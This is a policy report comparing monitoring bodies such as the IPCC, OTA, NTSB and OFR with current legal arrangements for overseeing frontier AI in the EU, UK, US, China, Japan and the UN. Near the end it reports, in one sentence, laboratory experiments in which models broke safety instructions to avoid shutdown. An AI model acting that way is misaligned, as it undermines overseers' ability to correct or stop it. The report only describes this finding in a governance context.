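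The first administrations required to report largely ignored the schedule. Mother Jones recounts that the Clinton administration did not produce a comprehensive assessment until 2000, a decade after the law passed. George W. Bush's administration let the next deadline pass in 2004 and planned a series of shorter studies on separate topics. Three environmental groups sued. In August 2007 a federal judge ordered the government to produce an assessment by 31 May 2008, and the government released it two days early.

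Outsiders could enforce the deadline because a judge only had to check the date to see that the government had missed it. The court could not control who wrote the assessment or how good it was, because the Act leaves both to the executive.

The government used that freedom in 2025. In April it cancelled the contract for the staff who supported the assessments, then dismissed nearly 400 scientists who had volunteered to write the sixth assessment, telling them its scope was under review. By early July the programme's website, which carried the earlier assessments, was offline. In August Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the administration was reviewing those assessments and would publish updated versions. The American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society invited researchers to submit papers to a joint collection, but no law requires Congress or the President to receive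 it.

The fifth assessment appeared in November 2023, so the sixth is due in November 2027. Until then a court would probably have little to enforce, even though the government has dismissed the volunteers who were to write the report. A later administration could recruit them again, but they may hesitate. If this administration submits a short report by hand-picked authors, a judge will face a much harder question than the one in 2007.

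A legislature can get advice that is independent of the executive by employing its own advisers. The US Congress did this in 1972 when it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Members were voting on supersonic airliners, pesticides and missile defences with few experts of their own, while the agencies seeking funding had many.

A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the OTA. Committee chairs could request a study. The staff, fewer than 200 people, convened a panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the subject, and usually took a year or two to produce a report. In it they set out options and their likely consequences, but generally did not recommend one. Over 23 years the office published about 750 reports and other studies on subjects from acid rain to the polygraph.

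Republicans won both houses in 1994 and promised to cut federal spending, including Congress's own budget. The OTA cost about $22 million a year. Its critics said its reports often arrived after the vote and that Congress could get similar advice from universities, the National Academies or its other support agencies. Some conservatives had also distrusted it since the 1980s, when its reports cast doubt on President Reagan's plan to defend against nuclear missiles. Congress withdrew its funding, and the office closed at the end of September 1995.

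Historians disagree about how much the missile defence reports contributed to the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The simplest explanation is that the majority in Congress wanted something to cut and the OTA had few defenders. It served committee chairs, most of whom had just lost those positions, and few voters had heard of it. The equal split between the parties on its board had helped to keep its work fair, but did not secure enough votes for its budget.

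Congress never repealed the 1972 Act and could revive the OTA by funding it again. Supporters have tried several times and failed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken over some of the work and opened a larger science and technology team in 2019. The Council of Economic Advisers nearly ended the same way in 1953, but a new President wanted it back, while the OTA had no supporter with comparable influence in 1995.

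### Agreement line by line

Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It assesses published research and does none of its own. Volunteer scientists write the assessments in chapters that run to thousands of pages, and then draft a much shorter summary for policymakers.

Under rules collected by the IPCC (2018), governments "accept" the chapters without discussing them line by line. According to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet, this means they regard the chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. Governments must "approve" the summary, which delegates go through sentence by sentence with the authors in the room until nobody objects. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters.

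Governments put up with this because the summary is the part people use. Hughes's *The Politics of Approval* (2024) traces how its sentences and figures are used in ministers' speeches, press coverage and climate negotiations. A government that has agreed to a sentence will find it harder to dismiss later as the opinion of foreign scientists.

Approving a scientific summary makes it harder for governments to disown the findings later, but they still can. In October 2018 governments approved a summary by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would not let the conference "welcome" the report and offered only to "note" it. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the panel.

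The procedure is slow and it changes the text. Delegates took from 14 to 27 February 2022 to approve a 35-page summary on the effects of climate change, or about two and a half pages a day (Bomzan, 2022, in *IPCC*). They spent much of that time on two disputes, one over "losses and damages" and the other over proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. A year later, delegates from 195 countries spent a week on the summary of the panel's final synthesis. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC* drew on the only press account from inside the room and concluded that large emitters and fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, had weakened the summary's message.

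Governments can also cut material that embarrasses them. In 2014 they removed figures grouping countries' emissions by national income from an IPCC summary. The information stayed in the longer report, which was public but had few readers. This is a fair argument for keeping the longer report's chapters out of the negotiation, as the IPCC does.

The two weeks of approval come at the end of a much longer process. For a special report on cities, the authors first met in March 2025, reviewers could comment on drafts in three rounds, and the panel scheduled approval for March 2027. A full assessment takes five to eight years. For a physical process that unfolds over decades, this seems a reasonable time to spend getting nearly every government to agree.

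### Getting data out of private companies

None of the bodies discussed so far depends mainly on information that companies would rather keep private. After the 2008 crash, American regulators knew a lot about individual banks but much less about how one firm's failure would spread to others. In response, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created two linked bodies. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, chaired by the Treasury Secretary, brings together the heads of the regulatory agencies and has ten voting members. The Office of Financial Research (OFR), inside the Treasury, collects data and does research for the council.

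The office has strong powers, at least in law. It may require regular reports from any financial company to judge whether the company, or a market it trades in, threatens financial stability. It must first check whether a regulator already has the information, so that companies do not report it twice. *Purpose and duties of the Office* in the U.S. Code lets the director issue a subpoena after finding in writing that the office needs the data, and a court can punish a company that still refuses. The director must testify to Congress every year, and no official may insist on seeing the testimony beforehand. It must include a statement that the views are the director's own.

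The office has been slow to use these powers. Banks and investment funds borrow large sums overnight through "repo" loans, in which the borrower hands over securities as a guarantee. Regulators had data on some parts of this market, but firms did not report loans in a segment worth about $2 trillion, where they deal with each other directly. The office ran small voluntary surveys of this segment in 2015 and 2022. It did not adopt a rule requiring firms to report until May 2024, nearly 14 years after it got the power to do so.

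Politics explains some of the delay. Large banks pay for the office through a fee, so shrinking it saves taxpayers very little, but the Treasury has much influence over its budget. In 2017 and 2018 the Treasury cut that budget by about a quarter and planned to reduce the staff from a little over 200 to about 140, although Congress had not changed the office's powers. To use its subpoena power well, the office needs analysts who know what to ask for and can interpret what it receives.

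Dodd-Frank contains a second provision that looks attractive for AI. *Council authority* in the U.S. Code requires each voting member to submit a signed statement with the council's annual report. The member must state either that the government, the council and private companies are taking all reasonable steps to keep the financial system stable, or what further steps they should take. The drafters evidently wanted to stop officials from using the committee to avoid individual responsibility. An agency head who signed the first statement in December would have to explain that judgment if a crash came in March.

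Members have tended to get around this requirement by signing one common statement each year. In it, they choose the second option and cite the recommendations already in the report as the further steps. This complies with the law, but readers learn almost nothing about what any one regulator fears. A rule requiring each member to name the most serious risk in their own paragraph might work better, though officials who have to cooperate all year would still have good reasons to write similar paragraphs.

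The council has also tried to combine monitoring with regulation. It can place a large nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair, and it did this to four companies. One of them, the insurer MetLife, persuaded a judge to overturn the decision in 2016, and the council had released the other three by the end of 2018. The companies had become somewhat safer and the council somewhat more lenient, and it is hard to separate the two effects. Companies have a reason to contest the figures when the body that collects them can also impose expensive rules. The NTSB avoids most of that conflict because it cannot regulate anyone.

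### The six bodies compared

| Body | Legal basis | Size | Access to data | Reporting interval | Duty to respond | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change Committee (UK) | Climate Change Act 2008 | Chair and 5 to 8 members, with a staff | Official statistics and its own research | Yearly | Minister, by 15 October | Government answers, then often does too little |
| National climate assessment (US) | Global Change Research Act of 1990 | Nearly 400 volunteer authors before April 2025 | Federal research and published science | At least every 4 years | None | Missed deadlines, then dismissal of the authors |
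| IPCC | Decision of two UN agencies, 1988 | 195 governments and hundreds of authors | Published science | 5 to 8 years for a full assessment | None | Slow, and governments soften the summary |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council and OFR (US) | Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 | 10 voting members; OFR about 200 staff before the 2018 cuts | Compulsory reports and subpoenas | Yearly | None for the annual report | Powers little used, staff cut |
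| NTSB (US) | Acts of 1966 and 1974 | 5 members, about 400 staff | Wreckage, subpoenas and help from industry | After each major accident | Transportation Secretary, within 90 days | Acts after the harm; cannot compel adoption |
| OTA (US), 1972 to 1995 | Technology Assessment Act of 1972 | 12 legislators on the board, under 200 staff | Mostly voluntary, from agencies and experts | On request | None | Congress stopped the money |

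The two bodies that others are legally required to answer do get written responses, roughly on the legal timetable. Such a requirement takes few resources and seems to work across quite different subjects. The strength of a body's legal basis predicts its survival less well than one might expect. The IPCC has the weakest legal basis but has outlived the OTA by three decades, perhaps because many governments fund it and no single one can close it.

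In the American cases, governments weakened these bodies mainly by withdrawing their funding or removing their people, without changing the statute. Courts have helped only where the law specified a date or a number.

### Where AI differs

UK emissions fell by 1.8 per cent in 2025, so it matters little if a minister responds to the Climate Change Committee two weeks late, because the figures will barely have changed. AI is changing much faster. If the length of programming tasks that AI agents can reliably complete kept tripling every year, as it did in the year to early 2026, it would grow about ninefold in the two years the IPCC needs for a special report, and about 80-fold in the four years between American climate assessments. The 80-fold figure should not be taken as a forecast, but an AI assessment published every four years would, for most of that time, describe systems that people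 no longer use.

Even the British timetable leaves almost four months between the committee's report and the minister's reply, which is long enough for a developer to release a new model. The NTSB partly avoids this problem because it can issue warnings before it finishes an investigation. After the Washington collision, it issued urgent recommendations within six weeks, while its final findings took about a year. A body that monitors AI could also issue urgent warnings before its full findings, but it would first have to notice the problem, and a dangerous capability may leave no evidence as obvious as a crash.

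The second difference is that developers hold the most important evidence about AI. Scientists in any country can measure carbon dioxide in the air, and a government's reported emissions can be checked against its own fuel statistics and data from satellites run by others. An IPCC for AI that relied on published research would see mainly what developers had chosen to release, however careful its authors were.

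Dodd-Frank comes closest to dealing with this, and its compulsory reports are the mechanism most worth copying. But the OFR started with advantages that an AI body would lack. Banks already kept accounts in standard forms, examiners already visited them, and the law could require the office to ask the existing regulator first. Even so, the office took nearly 14 years to begin collecting data on one part of one market. Even if a legislature gave an AI body the same subpoena power on its first day, the body would still have to work out which records to demand, in what format, and how to tell whether a developer had left something out.

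The NTSB's party system uses the industry's knowledge without letting the industry write the conclusions. This depends on investigators who can tell when a manufacturer's engineer is steering them, and the board has been training such people since the 1960s. It also depends on accidents being known to have happened. An airline cannot hide a crash, but an AI company may be the only one to know that its model did something alarming in a test.

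## Who must monitor frontier AI under present law?

As of 1 December 2026, few public bodies had a legal duty to monitor frontier AI. The European Commission can require developers to hand over documents and can test their models. California agencies' first annual reports are due on 1 January 2027, and a committee of senior Pentagon officials must give Congress a single report a month later. The British and American institutes that test new models for their governments have no statutory basis, so either government could close its institute without a legislative vote. Most other American activity consists of White House arrangements, which a president can withdraw, and bills, which lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

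### The European Union can demand answers

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, most directly addresses the problem that only the developer may know what its model did in a test. Suppose a company puts a model on the European market that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. If training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, Article 51 presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", and Article 52 requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks.

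The AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles these models, can then request documents under Article 91, stating its purpose and setting a deadline. If the documents are not enough to show whether the company is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and the company must give them access to the model, including its source code if necessary. The Commission can also open an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Under Article 93 it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

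Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties began only on 2 August 2026, so they were four months old at the start of December. The Act does not oblige the Commission to announce a request for documents or an evaluation, and confidentiality rules protect what it learns. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how active the AI Office has been since August, and the lack of a public fine is weak evidence either way.

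These are powers to supervise companies, which is narrower than monitoring frontier AI. Article 89 is titled "Monitoring actions", but it concerns whether developers comply with the Act and the codes of practice they have signed. The closest provision to general monitoring is in the Commission's decision of January 2024, which set up the AI Office and gave it the tasks of developing benchmarks and watching for unforeseen risks from general-purpose models. The Commission can change that decision without the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, which is required to change the Act.

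The Act gives the public little information. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, and it must report to the Parliament and member states on how the whole Act is working by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Act does not require a yearly account of what frontier models can do. The AI Office could write one from the information it is entitled to collect. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, though only some worked on safety.

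### Britain has an institute but no law

Britain, by contrast, has a capable testing body with no legal power. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak's government turned a temporary taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and spends about £66 million a year. AISI has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before release, under agreements that each company could end.

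AISI reports to ministers. It has chosen to publish a good deal, including a December 2025 report on how frontier capabilities were changing, but it has no duty to publish another. Parliament has no right to a yearly report like the one it gets from the Climate Change Committee, and ministers have no duty to respond to AISI's findings. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and moved its focus towards crime and national security, without needing Parliament's approval.

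In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to look for suitable legislation on the most powerful models, but no bill had followed by the autumn of 2026. AISI's arrangement with developers has worked better than its legal position would suggest, because developers want good relations with a government and are glad to fix the flaws AISI's engineers find. This gives AISI some influence over companies while its tests are useful to them, but that influence would probably be weakest over a company with something to hide.

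### China and Japan

Chinese law places duties mostly on companies whose AI services are open to the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company offering a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. Article 19 lets officials inspect the company, which must explain where its training data came from and how the algorithm works. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of the services it has registered.

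This gives officials more detail about training data than most Western governments can demand. But the Measures do not apply to a model that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public in China, so they could miss a laboratory's most advanced internal system. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is broader. Its Article 20 commits the state to strengthening AI "risk monitoring and assessment", but does not specify which agency must do this, how often, or who should read the results.

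Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 comes close to imposing a true monitoring duty. Article 16 requires the state to collect information on trends in AI research and use at home and abroad, to analyse cases in which misuse has harmed people's rights, and to use the results to guide and advise developers and users. Companies that use AI have a duty to cooperate, but the Act has no penalties, so officials cannot use it to penalise a foreign developer that refuses to share its test results. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, names a testing institute but permits, rather than requires, the science minister to run one.

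### State agencies in America

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires these companies to publish information and gives recurring work to three public bodies, whose first reports are due from 1 January 2027.

The Office of Emergency Services must tell the Governor and the legislature each year about the safety incidents that developers and the public have reported to it. The Attorney General must report each year on warnings from the companies' employees. Both offices combine cases and remove names, which protects the people and companies involved but will make the reports hard for readers to check while there are few cases.

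Every year, the California Department of Technology must review recent evidence and advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which includes checking whether the compute threshold is out of date. The legislature has no duty to act on the advice.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The office will collect filings from large developers and report yearly. The department can recover the cost from the developers, which should make the office's funding more secure than if it depended on a yearly vote. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related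 frontier-safety statutes.

The federal government may undo some of these state requirements. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If a court struck down developers' duties to report to a state, the state's agencies might still have to write yearly reports, but with very little information to include.

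### The Pentagon committee

Congress has passed one law directing officials to study where advanced AI is heading. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text.

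The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the department's heads of purchasing, research, intelligence and finance. The committee must forecast how AI models and the technologies behind them, including any that could lead to artificial general intelligence, will develop over several periods, and assess what America's adversaries are likely to do. It must also write a policy for evaluating and adopting systems "more advanced than any existing" ones. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed much the same body, called the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, in a July 2025 bill (U.S. Congress, 2025).

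The committee must meet at least every three months. By 31 January 2027 the Deputy Secretary must send its findings to the congressional defence committees and publish the unclassified part. All the requirements end on 31 December 2027.

No public account of the committee's meetings seems to have appeared by the start of December 2026, and the law did not require one. The January report will be the committee's first real test. Section 1535 gives it no separate money or staff and no right to question developers, and its members all have demanding jobs already. Its deputies and vice chiefs have far more authority to act on a forecast than the Council of Economic Advisers does, but they will depend on someone junior to produce the forecast.

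The record of another Pentagon body suggests that the requirement for quarterly meetings is worth having. The department's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 because the staff who organised it had other priorities. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, attributed part of the risk of another lapse to the lack of a charter setting how often the council should meet. But a charter would not have fixed the staff shortage, and in February 2026 the division responsible had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts.

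Two other provisions of the same act concern models and laboratories more directly. Section 1533 creates a Pentagon team to assess the AI models the department uses. The team must assess major systems by 2028 and will close by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). Section 6601 directs the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Lawfare notes that Congress had put that centre into law a year earlier, which it has not done for the Commerce Department's AI centre.

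Congress passes a defence act every year, so legislators can use it to carry AI provisions that would not get a vote on their own. LawAI, a legal research group, calls the act one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy. But under such provisions the Pentagon does the monitoring and reports to the defence committees, so questions about AI and fraud, or about a school chatbot, have no obvious place in the January report.

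### What a president can withdraw

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that CAISI still lacks formal authorisation from Congress. Congress has nonetheless appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is a small fraction of AISI's budget.

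No statute governs CAISI, so it has no fixed list of things to measure, no reporting date and no right to see a model. A Commerce Secretary could assign its staff to other work at any time. Congress could object by attaching conditions to the next appropriation, but only if it knew about the change.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It directs agencies to design a framework under which developers can let the government examine certain new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order rules out using the framework as a mandatory licence or approval, so a developer that stays out breaks no rule. By October, as Conner noted, the administration had still not published the framework.

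The White House accord of September 2026 gives companies a larger share of the monitoring. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page promise of internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists these checks but does not mention sending the results to the government. Trump called the standards "morally binding".

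On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal effort. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that they answer to the President and his chief of staff. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority the job carried, or whether it included reviewing the most advanced models.

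At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force agreed to ask the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a study of the risks, and to work out how laboratories should warn the government of breaches and hacks. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It also set up three committees, on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the White House established the group for only 120 days. If that period began with the first meeting, it ends on 12 February 2027 unless extended.

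Unlike CAISI, the Super Intelligence Force has direct access to the President through people he chose. A warning from Clayton could reach the President the same day. But the force is much closer to an ad hoc commission than to a standing body. The risk study will describe the risks at one point in time, and nobody has a duty to repeat it.

Federal monitoring of AI developers has already ended once because a president revoked the order behind it. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of their safety tests. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting this information every quarter, which would have produced a regular series. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. An order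 can start monitoring within months, which is an advantage over a statute when a problem is urgent, but it is an unreliable basis for a ten-year series.

### The bills, and who would watch what

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to replace these arrangements with law. The table shows where each proposal stood at the start of December 2026. "Authorised" money is only a ceiling on an agency's funding, and Congress must appropriate the money separately.

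| Proposal | Who would watch what | For whom | Money | When Congress ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI codification | CAISI would evaluate American and foreign AI systems | Commerce Secretary, who appoints the director | $20 million a year authorised for 2027 to 2032 | Lapses |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | A new Commerce official would collect reports; licensed private firms would assess the largest developers | Commerce Department and Attorneys General; Congress on emergency orders | None in the sponsor's summary | Lapses; Trahan is already rewriting it |
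| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government would oversee safety plans and incident reports; the announcement names no agency | Not specified in the announcement | None in the announcement | Only an outline, so there is no bill to lapse |
| American AI Security Act | NSA would examine powerful models before release | Government and developers | No figure announced | Lapses |
| Joint or select committee on AI | Members of Congress would hold inquiries | One or both chambers | Congress's own budget | Only an idea |

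The proposal to put CAISI into law is the least disputed. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, and FedScoop lists monitoring AI progress among CAISI's tasks. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the text on CAISI came from an older bipartisan bill and covered evaluations of both American systems and those from competitor countries.

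In late June, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a separate CAISI bill with $20 million a year for six years, or $120 million in total, compared with $300 million over three years in the draft. Obernolte called the lower figure insufficient and offered an amendment to restore the $100 million a year, but withdrew it because, he said, nobody yet knew how much the work would cost. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Roll Call reports that the committee's chairman promised to get the number right later.

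The cap could matter more than the money, because a centre that must follow several developers needs people who can run difficult tests on each new release, and it competes with those developers to hire them. If a statute required CAISI to monitor progress but left it with too few testers, the centre would repeat the experience of the Office of Financial Research, which was slow to use its strong powers.

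On 23 July, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the FRONTIER Act, a bill about catastrophic risk, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would keep a public register of large developers and receive their incident reports. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of recent AI spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation", a private firm, licensed by the Under Secretary, that would have access to unredacted records at any time. A firm that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

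Under this arrangement, a private firm would be closest to the evidence, an official would oversee the firm, and the GAO would audit the whole market, reporting each year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the companies that pay them. The sponsors evidently anticipated this conflict of interest. Congress would receive every emergency order and a twice-yearly report on their use, but no regular assessment of frontier AI. In a year without emergencies, the reports could be accurate and nearly empty even if capabilities changed a great deal.

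According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds for covering a developer, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If a smaller company learned to train a dangerous model with less than 10²⁶ operations, Congress might have to amend the law to cover that company. California's yearly review of definitions looks like the better design, even though it produces only advice.

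As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from placing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. State agencies might then lose the filings they need for their yearly reports. On 19 November Trahan released a new outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so stronger state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Those requirements would cover work inside a company that customers never see. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that the full text was still unavailable.

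Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's outline. The act would require safety plans, incident reports and greater transparency, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a dangerous model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, promises "strong government oversight" but does not name the agency that would provide it. For monitoring, this is the most important open question, because company reports are useful only if an agency can review them well. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), NIST would lead the testing under a separate proposal from Senator Warner with the same short name.

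The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make the June order's voluntary examination compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA each covered model before release, along with information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to do this.

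He may well be right about clearances, though the NSA's findings would then be hard for anyone else to check. MeriTalk also notes that under the bill, the developer may release the model anyway if the government misses its deadline. That protects companies from a slow bureaucracy, but it also means that a shortage of NSA testers would allow models to be released without the compulsory review.

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closer than any of these to monitoring on behalf of a legislature. It would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for advanced AI. Its stated purpose is to give Congress empirical data for overseeing AI (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). It has not passed either, and it too will lapse in January.

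### What happens on 3 January

A bill that has not become law by the end of a Congress expires, along with any committee votes on it. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but the Science Committee would have to vote on CAISI again. In September, Obernolte hoped to combine the committee's AI bills for a vote in December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none had reached the House floor by September. Gottheimer introduced his bill with only 54 days left in the Congress, so he was presumably writing for the next one.

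Democrats will control that Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. He has repeatedly rejected AI regulation. He might more readily accept a bill that only requires measurement and reporting, and the unanimous vote on CAISI suggests that such a bill could get Republican support. None of the sponsors has tested this by offering one.

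### A joint committee, or a select one

Congress could also do some of the monitoring itself. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined to rule out a House select panel on AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer had not taken a position.

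The House can create a select committee by a single vote, without the Senate, give it subpoena power and fund it from the House's committee budget. The committee expires with that Congress unless the next House renews it, as the House did in 2025 with its select committee on competition with China. A joint committee needs the approval of both chambers, but if Congress creates it by statute, it continues from one Congress to the next, as the Joint Economic Committee has since 1946.

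The strongest case for either panel is that AI fits the existing committees badly. The Great American AI Act was divided into 11 bills because the whole Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees. No chair saw the entire subject, but each has a part of it to defend, so chairs resist a new panel. A committee that could hold hearings but not write bills would take less power from them. The Joint Economic Committee works this way, but chairs can usually ignore it.

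A joint committee for AI would also need a regular report to examine, and no federal law now requires an AI counterpart to the President's Economic Report. The Pentagon committee will send its findings to the defence committees in January, and the White House risk study will go to the White House. Without a regular report, a joint committee would have to gather its own information through hearings, and would probably spend many of them on the latest incidents.

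In November more than two dozen House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran. When an AI system malfunctions or an attacker compromises one, they plan to call their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, work out what happened and tell their colleagues. Under House rules, a caucus has no budget, staff or subpoena power of its own, so it will depend on what those contacts are willing to share.

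## What have expert panels on AI achieved?

Governments that cannot examine frontier models themselves can ask experts what is known about them. Since 2020 the US Congress, the governments that met at Bletchley Park, the European Union and the United Nations have each set up a body for this. Their reports have been useful summaries, but it is hard to trace much government action to them. Only the EU panel can make a regulator respond, and no attempt to do so had been announced by 1 December 2026.

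| Body | Members and who chooses them | What they may see | How they agree | How often they report | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40, appointed by the General Assembly | Public evidence and whatever developers volunteer | "Broad consensus" | Yearly, with briefs in between | Nobody |
| EU scientific panel | 60, appointed by the Commission | Company documents, if the AI Office agrees | Majority vote for an alert | No fixed date | The AI Office, within two weeks of an alert |
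| *International AI Safety Report* | Over 100 contributors, with advisers nominated by governments | Public evidence and whatever developers volunteer | The experts decide after comments | Yearly so far, with updates | Nobody |
| US National AI Advisory Committee | 26 (27 at first), appointed by the Commerce Secretary | Mostly public evidence | Votes in open meetings | At least every three years | Nobody |

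### The United Nations panel

UN member states promised to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in 2024. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The resolution provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. The members are to synthesise existing research in a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it.

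In February 2026 the Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, joined despite their government's vote.

The members first met in person in April and published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. The report draws much of its evidence from work already published by others. It cites estimates that 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15 per cent is in China. On AI agents, it cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. On loss of control, it cites laboratory experiments in which models broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.

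Frontier AI is only part of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report*, whose page lists seven domains that also cover farming, human rights and child safety. The panel's members admit that independent evidence is thin. They call the institutions that could supply it "embryonic" and find that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This rule helped 40 people to publish within three months of meeting, but it does not show which findings divided them. Governments did not negotiate the wording, although they do negotiate the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. That saved time, but no government has committed itself to any sentence in the report.

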